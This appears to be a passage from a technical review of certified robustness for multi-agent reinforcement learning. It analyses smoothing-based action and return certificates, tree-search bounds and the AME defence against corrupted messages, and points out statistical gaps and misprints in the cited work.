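A p-value measures the evidence that an action has a true majority, and this evidence does not depend on how much the action matters. For example, if a VDN agent's two actions have values 1.0 and 0.9 and get 5,050 and 4,950 votes, the p-value is 0.16, so the votes do not establish a majority. The importance factor is 0.495 × 0.1, or about 0.05, which brings the product down to 0.008. If the other agents have clear winners, this agent passes at α = 0.01. If the same rewards are expressed in units a hundred times smaller, the values become 100 and 90. The policy and the votes are the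 same, but the product is 0.8 and the agent fails.

Weighted p-values are an established tool in statistics. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) divides each p-value by a weight before comparing it with α/m, where m is the number of tests. Multiplying by IF_i is therefore the same as using a weight of 1/IF_i. But *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) guarantees control of the false discovery rate only for normalised weights, which must add up to m on this scale. Four agents with importance factors of 0.05 have weights of 20 each, which add up to 80 instead of 4. Running the procedure on the multiplied p-values at α = 0.01 is the same as running it on the original p-values at α = 0.2.

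According to *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025), weights that depend on the data must also be independent of the p-values, and their expected values must sum to at most m over the true null hypotheses. The importance factor is not independent of the p-value, because both use the same votes. It can also be negative, because the action that wins most often under noise may not have the highest value on the clean observation. A negative product is below every threshold, so the agent passes regardless of its votes. Mu's proofs do not cover the weighting, because they assume that each agent's leading action has a share of at least one half.

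Computing the factor from clean Q-values alone and rescaling the weights to add up to n would fix both statistical problems. The factor would still be doubtful, because it depends on the joint value of actions that the agent would not normally take, and the value networks' estimates for such actions are unreliable.

### Agents outside the certificate

An agent that fails the test gets radius zero, and the algorithm removes it before taking the minimum. It outputs this minimum as the radius D, along with the set of agents it applies to. If three agents have radii of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 and the fourth fails, D is 0.05, although an arbitrarily small perturbation might change the fourth agent's action. Mu and colleagues' theorem covers only the agents in the set. Their earlier definition of the team's radius, as the minimum over all agents, would give zero here.

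On Switch, the paper reports that D is not always the smallest of the four agents' radii, and explains this by saying that the method ignores agents with low impact. Multiplying the p-value by the importance factor has the opposite effect. A low factor shrinks the p-value, so the agent is more likely to stay in the set, while a high one makes the agent more likely to drop out. For example, if an agent has 5,150 votes for one action and 4,850 for another, its p-value is 0.0014, which is strong evidence of a majority. If the two actions' values differ by 20, the importance factor is 9.7 and the product is 0.0135, so the agent fails at α = 0.01 and its radius is left out of the minimum.

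In Switch this could hurt the team, because only one agent can pass through the corridor at a time, and an agent that enters at the wrong moment blocks the others. To be useful for a team, a certificate should either include every agent or list the excluded ones with a radius of zero.

### Results on Checkers and Switch

In Checkers, one agent earns 10 points for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the other earns or loses 1. The agent with the larger rewards should eat the apples, and its partner should clear the lemons out of the way. In the QMIX team, the two agents had similar radii at σ = 0.03, and Agent 2 was slightly more robust at σ = 0.1. In the VDN team, Agent 2 always had a much larger radius than Agent 1.

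Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN's simple sum of values lets one agent settle for a lazy strategy once the other has learned a useful one, while QMIX pushes both to learn. This explanation is plausible but untested. They report no repeated training runs, so the difference could be specific to one VDN team.

They show the per-agent radii only as plots, but the tree search gives numbers for the smallest radius it met:

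| Team | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 0.0117 | 0.0221 | 0.0309 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 0.0144 | 0.0369 | 0.0384 |
| VDN, Switch | 0.0147 | 0.284 | 0.036 |
| QMIX, Switch | 0.0173 | 0.0233 | 0.038 |

The figure of 0.284 must be an error, because at σ = 0.06 the radius cannot exceed 0.199 even with 10,000 unanimous votes. A misplaced decimal point would explain it, since 0.0284 is in line with the other values, which lie between 0.31σ and 0.62σ. A radius of 0.31σ corresponds to a lower bound of only about 62% on the vote share.

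These radii measure how steady the actions are, regardless of how good they are. On Switch, the QMIX team returned −20, compared with 19.4 for VDN at σ = 0.03, yet its smallest radius was larger than VDN's at both σ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1. An agent that takes the same action whatever it observes has the largest possible radius. Lazy agents should therefore look robust, which fits Mu and colleagues' explanation of the VDN results.

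### Dividing the error probability instead

Dividing α by the number of tests would remove most of these problems and reduce the certified radii only slightly. The figures below are calculated from the smoothing formula, not taken from Mu and colleagues' experiments. They assume 10,000 votes per agent, α = 0.01 and votes that split between at most two actions.

| Votes for the leading action | One test | 4 agents, one state | 4 agents, 100 steps |
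|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.31σ | 3.24σ | 3.07σ |
| 90% | 1.24σ | 1.23σ | 1.21σ |
| 63% | 0.30σ | 0.30σ | 0.28σ |

Dividing the 1% failure probability among the tests ensures that all 400 radii hold together with probability at least 99%, whether or not the tests are independent. This shrinks the radius by about 7%, both for an agent with 63% of the votes and for one with unanimous votes. For ten agents over 100 steps, the largest possible radius is still 3.05σ. The reduction is small because the bound on a vote share depends only weakly on the confidence level. More noise samples would make up for it.

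This kind of certificate covers an ideal smoothed policy with exact vote shares, but a running agent decides by a finite vote. Near the edge of the radius, the true share of the leading action falls towards one half, and 10,000 votes can then pick the runner-up by chance. If the true share stays above 52%, the chance of this error is at most about 1 in 32,000 per decision, close to the 1 in 40,000 allowed for each of the 400 tests. Keeping the share above 52% requires subtracting about 0.05σ from every radius. This barely changes the radius when an agent's votes are unanimous, but removes another sixth of it when the leading action has 63% of the votes.

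### Perturbations that stay in memory

In Mu and colleagues' setup, each agent's policy depends on its whole history of observations and actions, but their certificate covers only a change to the current observation. For an agent with a recurrent memory, the certificate therefore no longer applies after the first altered observation, even if no action has changed.

Small errors can build up in an agent's memory. If the memory keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds the new observation, an attacker who adds 0.1 to every observation eventually shifts the memory by nearly 1.0. Every observation may be within its certified radius while the network's combined input of memory and observation is far from any input that was tested.

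One remedy is to smooth the history as well, by storing the agent's last k observations and rerunning the network on noisy copies of all of them at each decision. The radius would then limit the Euclidean length of the k perturbations joined together, so a radius of 3.07σ over 100 observations would allow 0.307σ at each step if the perturbations were equal in size. Storing 100 observations would also increase computation a hundredfold, to a million network steps per agent for each decision. Agents without memory avoid the problem, but they cannot use past observations.

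### Training a team for larger radii

Later work has used the certified radius as a training signal. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains single-agent policies to maximise it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tries a related idea on a team of four agents, each of which must cross an 8×8 grid with obstacles to reach its own goal. Each agent sees a 5×5 window with three binary layers, which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal. All four agents run the same network, so they share its weaknesses.

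With PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, 95.8% of agents reached their goals on clean observations, compared with 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack and noise settings.

Ahmed's first recipe, Adv-PPO, replaces about 30% of the training observations with attacked ones. The attacks target a frozen copy of the PPO policy, because attacking the policy being trained made its actions nearly deterministic. The recipe also penalises changes in the action probabilities under the worst perturbation it can find within a limit of 0.15 per entry, and under small random noise. The final network is the checkpoint that performs best under attack, rather than the one with the best clean score.

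The second recipe fine-tunes this network with MACER, a method that turns the smoothing radius into a training penalty. For each training observation, the algorithm runs the network on four noisy copies and estimates the shares of the leading action and the runner-up. If the leading action matches the clean action and the radius computed from these shares is below 0.20, the algorithm updates the network to increase the radius. Ahmed gave the penalty a small weight, 0.05, because weights of 0.30 or more stopped the policy from exploring.

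For comparison, Ahmed also applied MACER to a finished policy by training a separate network to copy it while enlarging the certified radius. The table gives the share of agents that reached their goals and the mean certified radius over 1,500 states, at σ = 0.10.

| Training | Clean success | Worst attacked setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| MACER, post hoc | 59.2% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
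| Adv-PPO with MACER, post hoc | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER during training | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

The policy that did worst under attack had the largest mean radius, 0.207. Ahmed used 500 noise samples and 99.9% confidence, which caps any radius at 0.221, so noise almost never changed this policy's action, but the action was often wrong. Ahmed attributes these errors to the copied policy reaching states that its teacher had never visited, where its training had taught it nothing. Training on the policy's own episodes avoids this.

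The radius does not explain the success of the second recipe either. Fine-tuning raised success in the worst setting from 59.2% to 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points over three runs, but the mean radius rose only from 0.139 to 0.141. Averaged over all 21 settings, success rose by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9). All three runs started from the same Adv-PPO network, so their spread understates how much the result might vary if the whole training were repeated.

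The attacks may also miss the worst case. Ahmed attributes the PPO team's 2.5% success rate to a one-step gradient attack with a limit of 0.20 per entry. A ten-step attack with the same limit left the team with a 72.5% success rate, even though Ahmed took the lowest result from five random starts. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, so the ten-step search evidently misses damaging perturbations.

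The certificate applies to a smoothed version of each policy, which votes over noisy observations. When Ahmed ran the policies this way at σ = 0.10, clean success fell to about 65% for all of them. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the network without smoothing, which leaves the deployed policy without a certificate, and uses the radius only to check how smooth the trained policy is.

Even the smoothed version's guarantee is much weaker than the attacks would require. Each observation has 75 entries, so an attack that changes each entry by up to 0.20 can have a Euclidean length of 1.73. A radius of 0.141 covers a change of only 0.016 in every entry, about a twelfth of the attack's limit. The radii are also averages over states, not minimums over the team. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, but an episode has up to 256 decisions by individual agents, so the chance that at least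 one certificate is wrong can reach about 26%.

Ahmed's motivating example is a sensor that reports a false obstacle. This changes a zero in the observation to a one, so the error has length 1.0, more than four times the largest radius that 500 samples can certify at σ = 0.10. Certifying against one false obstacle would require σ of at least 0.45 with 500 samples or 0.31 with 10,000, and noise at σ = 0.10 already lowers clean success by about 30 points.

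## Sampled certificates for the team's return

Per-agent radii bound the team's return only if every action in the episode has one. When some actions lack a radius, Mu and colleagues search a tree of the episodes that could follow. Another method treats the whole team as one agent and applies the percentile bound of Kumar and colleagues to its return, without certifying individual actions. The tree search can cover larger perturbations at each step, but its argument has a gap and it needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state. The percentile bound is proven, but it weakens quickly as the attacker perturbs more agents' observations.

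### Following both likely actions

The search starts from the initial state of an episode and reuses the votes and importance-weighted p-values of the per-state test. If an agent's weighted p-value is at most α, the search keeps only that agent's most frequent action as a possibility. Otherwise it keeps the two most frequent.

It then lists every joint action that these possibilities allow and runs the simulator one step for each. Each unsettled agent doubles the number of branches, so three give eight. The procedure repeats in each new state until the episode ends, and the lowest total reward on any branch is the certified team return.

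Each agent also has a radius at each visited state. For a settled agent, this is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence bound on the vote share of its leading action. For an unsettled agent, the formula is the same, but p is a lower confidence bound on the joint share of its two leading actions. The certificate's radius is the smallest of these over all agents and visited states. Branching uses more simulator time to get a larger radius. An agent whose votes split 5,000 to 5,000 has a joint share of 100% and a radius of 3.31σ, while a settled agent whose leading action gets 63% of the votes has a radius of 0.30σ.

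The search keeps the tree small by abandoning a branch once its running total exceeds the lowest return found so far. If rewards are never negative, such a branch cannot end with a lower return. The printed algorithm adds Q(s, a) to the running total at each step, which would sum estimates of the remaining return instead of rewards. This is probably a notation error, since the reported totals look like ordinary episode scores.

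### Results on Freeway and three team games

In the single-agent setting, Mu and colleagues compared their method with CROP's tree search on 200 steps of Freeway, using two Q-learning agents trained with SA-MDP, which penalises changes of action under perturbed observations. CROP's search starts with a perturbation limit of zero and records the smallest perturbation that could induce each action it has not yet followed. It repeatedly raises the limit to the next recorded value and explores the new branches, which gives a certified return for every limit. For both agents, the new method's curve of certified returns was higher than CROP's.

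They credit part of this gain to leaving out actions that received no votes, which is safe only for small perturbations. An action with no votes out of 10,000 could still have a true share of 0.03% at 95% confidence, so it could overtake a leader with half the votes once the perturbation exceeds about 1.7σ. The higher curve may also partly reflect a better policy, since the two methods certify different policies. CROP's agent acts on averaged Q-values, and theirs acts on votes.

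The table below gives the team's certified return, followed by its return under a PGD attack, which uses repeated gradient steps to search for a harmful perturbation. The results for Traffic Junction come from Mu's thesis. In this task, cars cross an intersection and lose 10 points per collision.

| Team | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers, 2 agents | 79.84 / 79.84 | 79.84 / 79.84 | 79.84 / 79.84 |
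| QMIX, Checkers, 2 agents | 19.96 / 19.96 | 19.96 / 19.96 | 19.96 / 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch, 4 agents | 19.4 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 19.4 | 14 / 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch, 4 agents | −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 |
| VDN, Traffic Junction, 4 agents | −103.1 / −102.83 | −103.25 / −103.25 | −105.36 / −105.36 |
| QMIX, Traffic Junction, 4 agents | −146.24 / −134.5 | −109.94 / −109.19 | −189.4 / −172.7 |
| VDN, Traffic Junction, 10 agents | −202 / −202 | −202 / −202 | −202 / −202 |
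| QMIX, Traffic Junction, 10 agents | −175.23 / −137.74 | −175.23 / −139.6 | −175.45 / −79 |

If a certificate is valid and an attack within its radius reaches the same return, that return is the exact worst case. By this test, no attack within the certified radius lowers the VDN team's return in Checkers. The QMIX team's policy in Switch fails even without an attack, and its exact worst case is −20, whereas a team that gets every agent home earns close to 20.

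The columns are not directly comparable because each noise level has its own radius. In Switch, VDN's certified return of 19.4 holds for perturbations up to 0.0147, and its certified return of 14 holds for perturbations up to 0.036. The value between them, 14.4, is listed with a radius of 0.284, which appears to be a misprint that the thesis repeats.

The agreement between the two numbers in each cell is weak evidence that the certificates are correct, because ordinary PGD is a poor attack on agents that vote over noise. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) adds smoothing noise to the observation while searching for the perturbation, so that the attack targets the network's behaviour under noise. Its smoothed Freeway agent scored 34.0 without an attack, 32.0 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the modified attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for both attacks. If the certificates were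 wrong, the modified attack might find returns below the certified ones.

### How a third action can win

The radius for an unsettled agent guarantees that its two leading actions together keep at least half the votes. A third action can still win if those two split their half and the third takes the other half.

Suppose the clean vote shares are 45%, 40% and 15%. The leading pair has a joint share of 85%, so the formula gives a radius of 1.04σ if sampling error is ignored. Suppose also that the third action occupies one side of a hyperplane and a perpendicular boundary separates the other two. A perturbation towards the hyperplane then raises the third action's share and lowers the other two in proportion. The third action takes the lead at 0.64σ, and at 1.04σ it has half the votes, against about 26% and 24% for the others. The tree has no branch for this action, so the lowest return in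 the tree may be too high.

Keeping more than two thirds of the votes would be enough, because at least one member of the pair would then have more than a third and every other action would have less. The corrected radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.43), or 0.61σ in this example. If the joint share is below two thirds, there is no corrected radius and the search has to branch on more actions.

Mu's thesis proves the radius step by step for a single leading action, but not for the pair. Its Freeway search offers a sound alternative. It compares the leader with each rival separately, and a rival can win only if the perturbation exceeds (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_leader) − Φ⁻¹(p_rival)). In the example, this gives 0.06σ for the second action and 0.46σ for the third, so a search with a limit of 0.3σ would follow two actions and one with a limit of 0.7σ would follow all three. Using this rule for every agent in a team would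 close the gap in the proof.

The published results may still hold after the correction. The certificates for Checkers and Switch have radii between 0.31σ and 0.62σ, so they remain valid if the leading pair of actions had at least 77% to 85% of the votes, depending on the team and noise level, wherever the search branched. Each agent in these two games has five actions, and Mu and colleagues do not report the pair's shares. In Traffic Junction an agent can only drive or stop, so the leading pair always has all the votes.

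### Negative rewards, chance events and the size of the tree

Mu and colleagues write that they made rewards non-negative so that pruning is valid, except for QMIX on Switch, where they ran every branch to the end. The reported scores are hard to reconcile with this description. In Switch, each agent earns 5 points for reaching home, so without penalties every return would be a multiple of 5, but returns such as 19.4 and 14.4 imply a small time penalty.

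A time penalty can make pruning unsafe. Suppose the search has found a return of 14.4 and reaches a branch where three agents are home and the total is 14.8. The rule cuts this branch, although the fourth agent could still wander until step 100 and bring the total below 14.4. The problem is worse in Traffic Junction, where all rewards are negative. Once the first complete episode scores −103, nearly every other branch starts above that total, so the rule cuts it immediately. The thesis does not mark these runs as unpruned, so their certified returns may come from only a few branches.

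Adding a constant to every reward would not fix this in general, because it raises the returns of long episodes more than those of short ones, and in Switch the long episodes are the worse ones. A safe rule adds the lowest total reward possible in the remaining steps to the running total, and abandons the branch only if the sum is no lower than the minimum found so far.

The tree also covers only the chance events that the simulator produced. In Traffic Junction, cars arrive at random and each follows one of three paths, chosen at random. Mu removes the randomness from Freeway by fixing its random seed, but the certificate then applies to only one sequence of events. If one built a separate tree for each of 100 random seeds, then with 95% confidence, at least 97% of all seeds would have a worst-case return no lower than the lowest of the 100. Mu reports run times from 30 minutes to two days,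 so 100 searches could take months on one machine.

Even for a single seed, the tree can become too large. If one agent is unsettled at each of 20 steps, the tree has over a million branches. In a team of four, voting in one state takes 40,000 network evaluations, so those 20 steps take about 42 billion. The search could store the worst remaining return for each state and time step and reuse it whenever another branch reaches that state at that step, but only if the agents have no memory. The number of evaluations would then depend on the number of distinct states instead of the number of paths.

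The chance that at least one confidence bound fails also grows with the tree. A tree of 1,000 states for four agents relies on 4,000 bounds, each of which can fail with probability 1%. Dividing the 1% among all of them lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.31σ to 3.01σ, but it requires fixing the maximum number of states before the search begins.

### Treating the team as one agent

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues allows a much simpler certificate for a team. Its proof divides an episode into two interacting systems. One contains the environment and the agent, and the other adds the attacker's perturbation and the Gaussian noise to each observation. The proof assumes almost nothing about the first system, which can have partial observations and a next step that depends on the entire past.

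A team fits this description if we join the observations of all n agents into one vector and treat the joint action as one action. Decentralised execution is the special case in which each agent's action depends only on its own part of the vector. If every agent adds independent Gaussian noise with the same σ, the joined noise has the distribution that the theorem requires. Each agent can draw its noise locally, without coordination.

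The team bound below is derived from the theorem, not quoted from a paper. Kumar and colleagues mention multi-agent settings only as future work. Later papers that certify the return of smoothed policies, such as *CAMP in the Odyssey* and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced ReCePS, consider one agent.

Suppose the attacker can alter the observations of at most m agents at each step, each by at most ε in Euclidean length, for H steps. The joined perturbation then has a length of at most

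B = ε√(mH).

If the smoothed team's return reaches some value with probability p without an attack, it reaches that value under attack with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√(mH)/σ). So every percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as some lower percentile of the clean return.

The table gives examples for ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and episodes of 200 steps. Its third column shows which of 10,000 clean returns, sorted from lowest to highest, gives a bound on the median with 95% confidence.

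| Attacked agents | Clean percentile that bounds the median under attack | Position among 10,000 clean returns | Guaranteed win rate if the clean rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24th | about 2,330th | 82.6% |
| 4 | 7.9th | about 740th | 59.1% |
| 16 | 0.23rd | 16th | 11.8% |

With one attacked agent, the median return under attack is guaranteed to be at least that of a mediocre clean episode. With sixteen, the guarantee drops to the return of the 16th-worst clean episode in 10,000.

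The formula depends on the number of attacked agent-steps, mH, not on the size of the team, so attacking four agents for 50 steps weakens the bound as much as attacking one for 200. The bound stays the same if the attacker chooses new victims at every step, and computing it does not require finding the most damaging subset of agents. Keeping the same guarantee against four times as many victims requires halving ε or doubling σ.

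Unlike an action certificate, the bound covers every way an error can spread through the team, because it compares whole episodes. This includes teammates who meet unfamiliar states and messages computed from altered observations. It also includes errors carried in memory, provided each agent adds noise to an observation once and stores the noisy version. If an agent instead adds fresh noise to five stored frames at every decision, each perturbation counts up to five times and the budget grows by a factor of up to √5. The bound does not cover an attacker who tampers with messages directly.

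The theorem also requires that the attacker choose each perturbation before seeing that step's noise, and that the clean episodes have the same starting states and dynamics as the attacked ones. The dynamics can be random, and the clean returns already include their effect. Agents whose sensors an attacker cannot reach need no noise, because they can count as part of the environment. If only four of sixteen agents have exposed sensors, the row for four applies and the other twelve can act on clean observations.

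The figures also assume an ℓ2 limit. If the attacker can instead change every entry of a 75-entry observation by 0.01, the perturbation to each agent's observation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.087. With one victim and the same σ, B/σ is then about 6.1, which is too large for 10,000 episodes to give a useful guarantee.

A bound on the mean return weakens sooner. Kumar and colleagues place a confidence band around the entire distribution of returns. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the band extends 1.36 percentage points on each side. If returns range from zero to some maximum, the certified mean against sixteen attacked agents cannot exceed 27% of that maximum, even if the team reaches it in every episode. For a game that ends in a win or a loss, replacing the band with an exact binomial bound raises this limit to 73%.

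### Comparing the two certificates

The growth with √m is tight, as the following game shows. Each of m agents reports the first entry of its noisy observation as its action, and the team wins if the sum of all reports over H steps stays below a threshold. An attacker who adds ε to that entry for every agent at every step shifts the sum by mHε, while the standard deviation of the sum is σ√(mH), so the probability of winning falls to exactly the value in the formula. A tighter bound for teams therefore has to use some property of the game.

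The tree search uses the game's structure by playing out the alternatives. In Switch, with σ = 0.1, its certificate for VDN covers a perturbation of 0.036 to each of four agents at every step. For episodes of up to 100 steps, this gives B/σ = 7.2, at which the percentile bound guarantees nothing. The percentile bound guarantees a median return of at least the clean 10th percentile only if each perturbation is at most 0.0064, less than a fifth as large. Part of the tree search's advantage could disappear once it accounts for third actions and time penalties.

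The percentile bound is loosest for teams whose members hardly affect one another. If sixteen robots perform separate errands, an attack on one can spoil only one errand, but the bound must also hold for games in which one robot's error ruins everything. The bound is a natural choice for closely linked teams when the attacker can reach only one or two agents.

With four agents and 100 steps, the percentile bound's 10,000 noisy episodes require four million network evaluations, the same number as a tree search that never branches. Each additional branch adds evaluations to the search, while the percentile bound's total stays fixed. The noisy episodes can also run in parallel, and they can come from a physical system that cannot be returned to an earlier state.

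The methods differ more after deployment. The tree search certifies a team in which each agent votes over noisy copies of its observation, running its network 10,000 times for every decision. The percentile bound instead applies to a team in which each agent acts on a single noisy observation. Voting would weaken this bound because the attacker's perturbation appears in every noisy copy. With 100 copies, the concatenated perturbation has ten times the ℓ2 norm of the original, so the attacker effectively has ten times the budget.

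A percentile certificate starts from the team's returns under noise with no attack, so the team has to perform well under unfiltered noise, which can be very hard. In the example with σ = 0.2, the noise on a 75-entry observation has a typical length of 1.73, or 173 times the attacker's limit. Half that noise level lowered the clean success of Ahmed's path-finding team by about 30 points. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents earned much lower clean rewards than the same agents without smoothing and were hardly more robust. They attribute this to adding the noise only at test time.

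For Q-learning agents, Sun and colleagues' remedy is to put a denoising network in front of the original one and train it both to reconstruct the clean observation and to give accurate Q-values. For PPO agents, they train the smoothed policy directly. On average, the new agents earned 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents under the strongest attack. The percentile bound still holds with a denoiser, because the denoiser processes the observation after the noise is added and so counts as part of the policy. They tested only single agents. In a team, each agent could use its own denoiser, but the denoiser would have to reconstruct the observation from only a partial view.

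## Counting proofs against corrupted messages

Noise-based certificates cover only attacks that move an observation a limited distance. They suit messages between agents poorly, because a false message can look ordinary and still be far from the true one. If an attacker changes a teammate's report of food at coordinates (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the change has a Euclidean length of 1.13, more than three times the largest radius that 10,000 noise samples can certify at σ = 0.1.

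In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022; ICLR 2023), Sun, Zheng and colleagues limit how many messages an attacker can corrupt, but not how much it can change each one. In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages per step. The attacker may rewrite any C of them, as long as C is less than half of the N − 1 messages, and the agent does not know which ones. Sun and colleagues call their defence Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) and describe it as the first certifiable defence against communication attacks in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

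### Voting over small subsets

AME trains a base policy whose input at each step is the agent's own history and a random subset of k messages. The training involves no attacks and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. After training, the agent runs the base policy on every possible subset of k messages. It then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median of each coordinate if they are continuous. With nine agents and k = 2, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs, so each decision takes 28 runs of one small network.

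Two corrupted messages appear together in one pair and with an honest message in 12 others, so they affect 13 pairs and leave 15 clean. An action with 14 or more votes must therefore have at least one vote from a clean pair. At every step, the agent can check whether an action has that many votes without knowing which messages are false.

The median of one coordinate's 28 suggested values lies between the 14th and 15th in sorted order. At most 13 of the values come from touched pairs, so at most 13 can be below the lowest clean suggestion, and the 14th is at or above it. Likewise, at most 13 can be above the highest clean suggestion, so the 15th is at or below it. The median therefore stays within the range of the clean suggestions whatever the attacker writes.

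In general, the median is safe if the clean subsets outnumber the touched ones, and a vote is safe if the winner's votes outnumber the touched subsets. The table shows these rules applied to an agent that receives eight messages.

| Corrupted messages | k | Touched subsets | Clean subsets | Median safe? | Votes a winner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 21 | yes | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 35 | yes | 22 |
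| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 15 | yes | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 20 | no | 37 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | yes | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 10 | no | 19 |

With three corrupted messages and k = 2, only ten of the 28 pairs are clean, and the guarantee for the median fails. Setting k = 1 restores it, because five of the eight single messages are clean. But the base policy then receives only one message at a time, so it cannot combine information from two teammates. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a larger k raised rewards when there was no attack but gave less protection against attacks. They recommend the largest k for which the guarantee holds, which is 2 when two of eight messages are corrupted.

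This choice leaves the vote little room for disagreement among clean pairs. An attacker who controls all 13 touched pairs can give their votes to an action that no clean pair suggests, so a certified winner needs 14 votes from the 15 clean pairs. If the clean pairs split 12 to 3, the attacker's action wins with 13 votes. That action correctly fails the certification check, but AME takes it anyway. With k = 1, a certified winner would need votes from only three of the six clean messages. Teams with discrete actions may therefore do better with a smaller k than the median rule suggests.

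When the check fails, an agent could also ignore all messages and act on its own observation, which this attacker cannot alter. It would need a policy trained for that case, and any guarantee about the return would have to account for that policy's actions.

### What the certificate covers

An action certificate normally guarantees that an attack leaves the action unchanged. AME guarantees only that some clean subset of messages would suggest the action. Suppose a car receives eight messages, two of them corrupted, and 13 of the 15 clean pairs suggest braking while two suggest accelerating. The attacker controls the other 13 pairs and makes them all vote for accelerating. Accelerating then wins by 15 votes to 13 and passes the check, although the car would probably have braked without the attack.

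For continuous actions, the certificate guarantees that each coordinate lies between the lowest and highest clean suggestions. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose clean suggestions are 40 and 50 miles per hour, where any speed in between should be safe. With steering, a value in between can be unsafe. If eight clean pairs suggest passing an obstacle on the left and seven on the right, the attacker can set the 13 touched suggestions to straight ahead. The 14th and 15th values are then both straight ahead, and the car hits the obstacle even though its action is within the certified range.

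The guarantee for discrete actions extends to the return. If the check passes at every step, the base policy could have taken each action under attack after drawing a clean subset. It could therefore have produced the whole attacked episode without an attacker, so the episode's return is no lower than the base policy's worst return on clean subsets. Sun and colleagues prove this for one agent while the others follow fixed policies. The same argument covers the team return if every agent uses AME, every check passes and the attacker alters only messages.

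This floor can be very low because it is the return of an episode with the worst possible subset at every step. In FoodCollector, one of the test games, an agent loses 0.5 points per step, for up to 200 steps, while it still has food to find. An agent that never eats therefore scores −100, and the floor is at or below that score if in every state some clean pair leads the agent away from its food. The base policy would almost never draw such a pair 200 times in a row by chance, but an attacker does not depend on chance. As the braking example shows, two clean votes can be enough to make a bad action win.

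For the same reason, sampling cannot establish the floor. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running the base policy during training. But the lowest return in 10,000 clean episodes shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 99.97% of clean episodes do no worse. The attacker may be able to force one of the remaining episodes. A valid floor would require a tree search like that of Mu and colleagues, which follows every action that any subset of the honest messages could lead to.

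The return bound for continuous actions has a different form. The return under attack is at least the base policy's clean expected return minus

(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the clean range, and V_max is the largest expected return in absolute value. ε_P measures how much the distribution of the next state differs between two such actions, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100 and both ε values at 0.01, the bound subtracts 100, which is as large as V_max and so leaves nothing. In a deterministic environment, two actions that lead to even slightly different states give ε_P = 2, and with the same γ the bound subtracts at least 198 times V_max. The formula is useful only when the clean suggestions are nearly the same or when the environment is so noisy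 that the choice among them hardly matters.

### Running only some of the subsets

In large teams, the number of subsets becomes a problem. With 30 agents, three corrupted messages and k = 5, there are 118,755 subsets per decision. AME can draw D subsets at random instead of using all of them, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

With nine agents, k = 2 and two corrupted messages, the chance that clean pairs form a majority of the draw at a single step is 54% for D = 1, 57% for D = 5, 66% for D = 15 and 86% for D = 25. Even at 86%, the chance that the guarantee holds for all 200 steps of an episode is effectively zero. Sun and colleagues object to an earlier ablation method for images because its guarantee becomes less likely to hold over many steps, but their own sampled version has the same weakness.

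A larger sample solves this for large teams. In the example with 30 agents, 55.4% of the subsets are clean, so by a normal approximation about 1,300 random subsets per decision would keep the chance of any failure below 1% over 200 steps. Fewer subsets are enough when their votes agree. If ten of the 28 pairs, drawn at random, all give the same action, that action could lack a clean vote only if all ten pairs contained a corrupted message. The probability of that is about 1 in 46,000, so an agent that relies only on unanimous votes of ten would be wrong in at most about 0.4% of 200-step episodes. Both results assume that the attacker doesn't know which subsets the agent will draw.

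Sun and colleagues also propose removing suspicious messages before the vote. They run the base policy with k = 1 on each message and measure how far the resulting action is from the median. Over twenty episodes with two hacked and six honest senders, the hacked senders' messages produced actions farther from the median. With 30 agents, removing one of three corrupted messages would allow k = 8 instead of 5. If the filter removes an honest message instead, only 35% of the subsets are clean at k = 8, so the guarantee is lost.

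### Experiments against learned attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three tasks and set k = 2 in the main comparisons. In FoodCollector, nine agents look for food of their own colour and tell a teammate when they see food of that teammate's colour. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products and share the demand they have observed. In the third task, nine agents each see a 5 × 5 patch of a handwritten digit, move around the image for five steps, exchange learned messages and classify the digit together.

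The main attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to minimise one victim's reward by rewriting C of its messages. AME was compared with policies that had no defence and policies trained against such attackers. Under strong attacks, both kinds sometimes did worse than an agent that did not communicate. The paper attributes the failure of adversarial training to the number of agents, the uncertainty about which messages are false and the large changes made to them. With one or two corrupted messages, AME earned close to the reward it earned without an attack.

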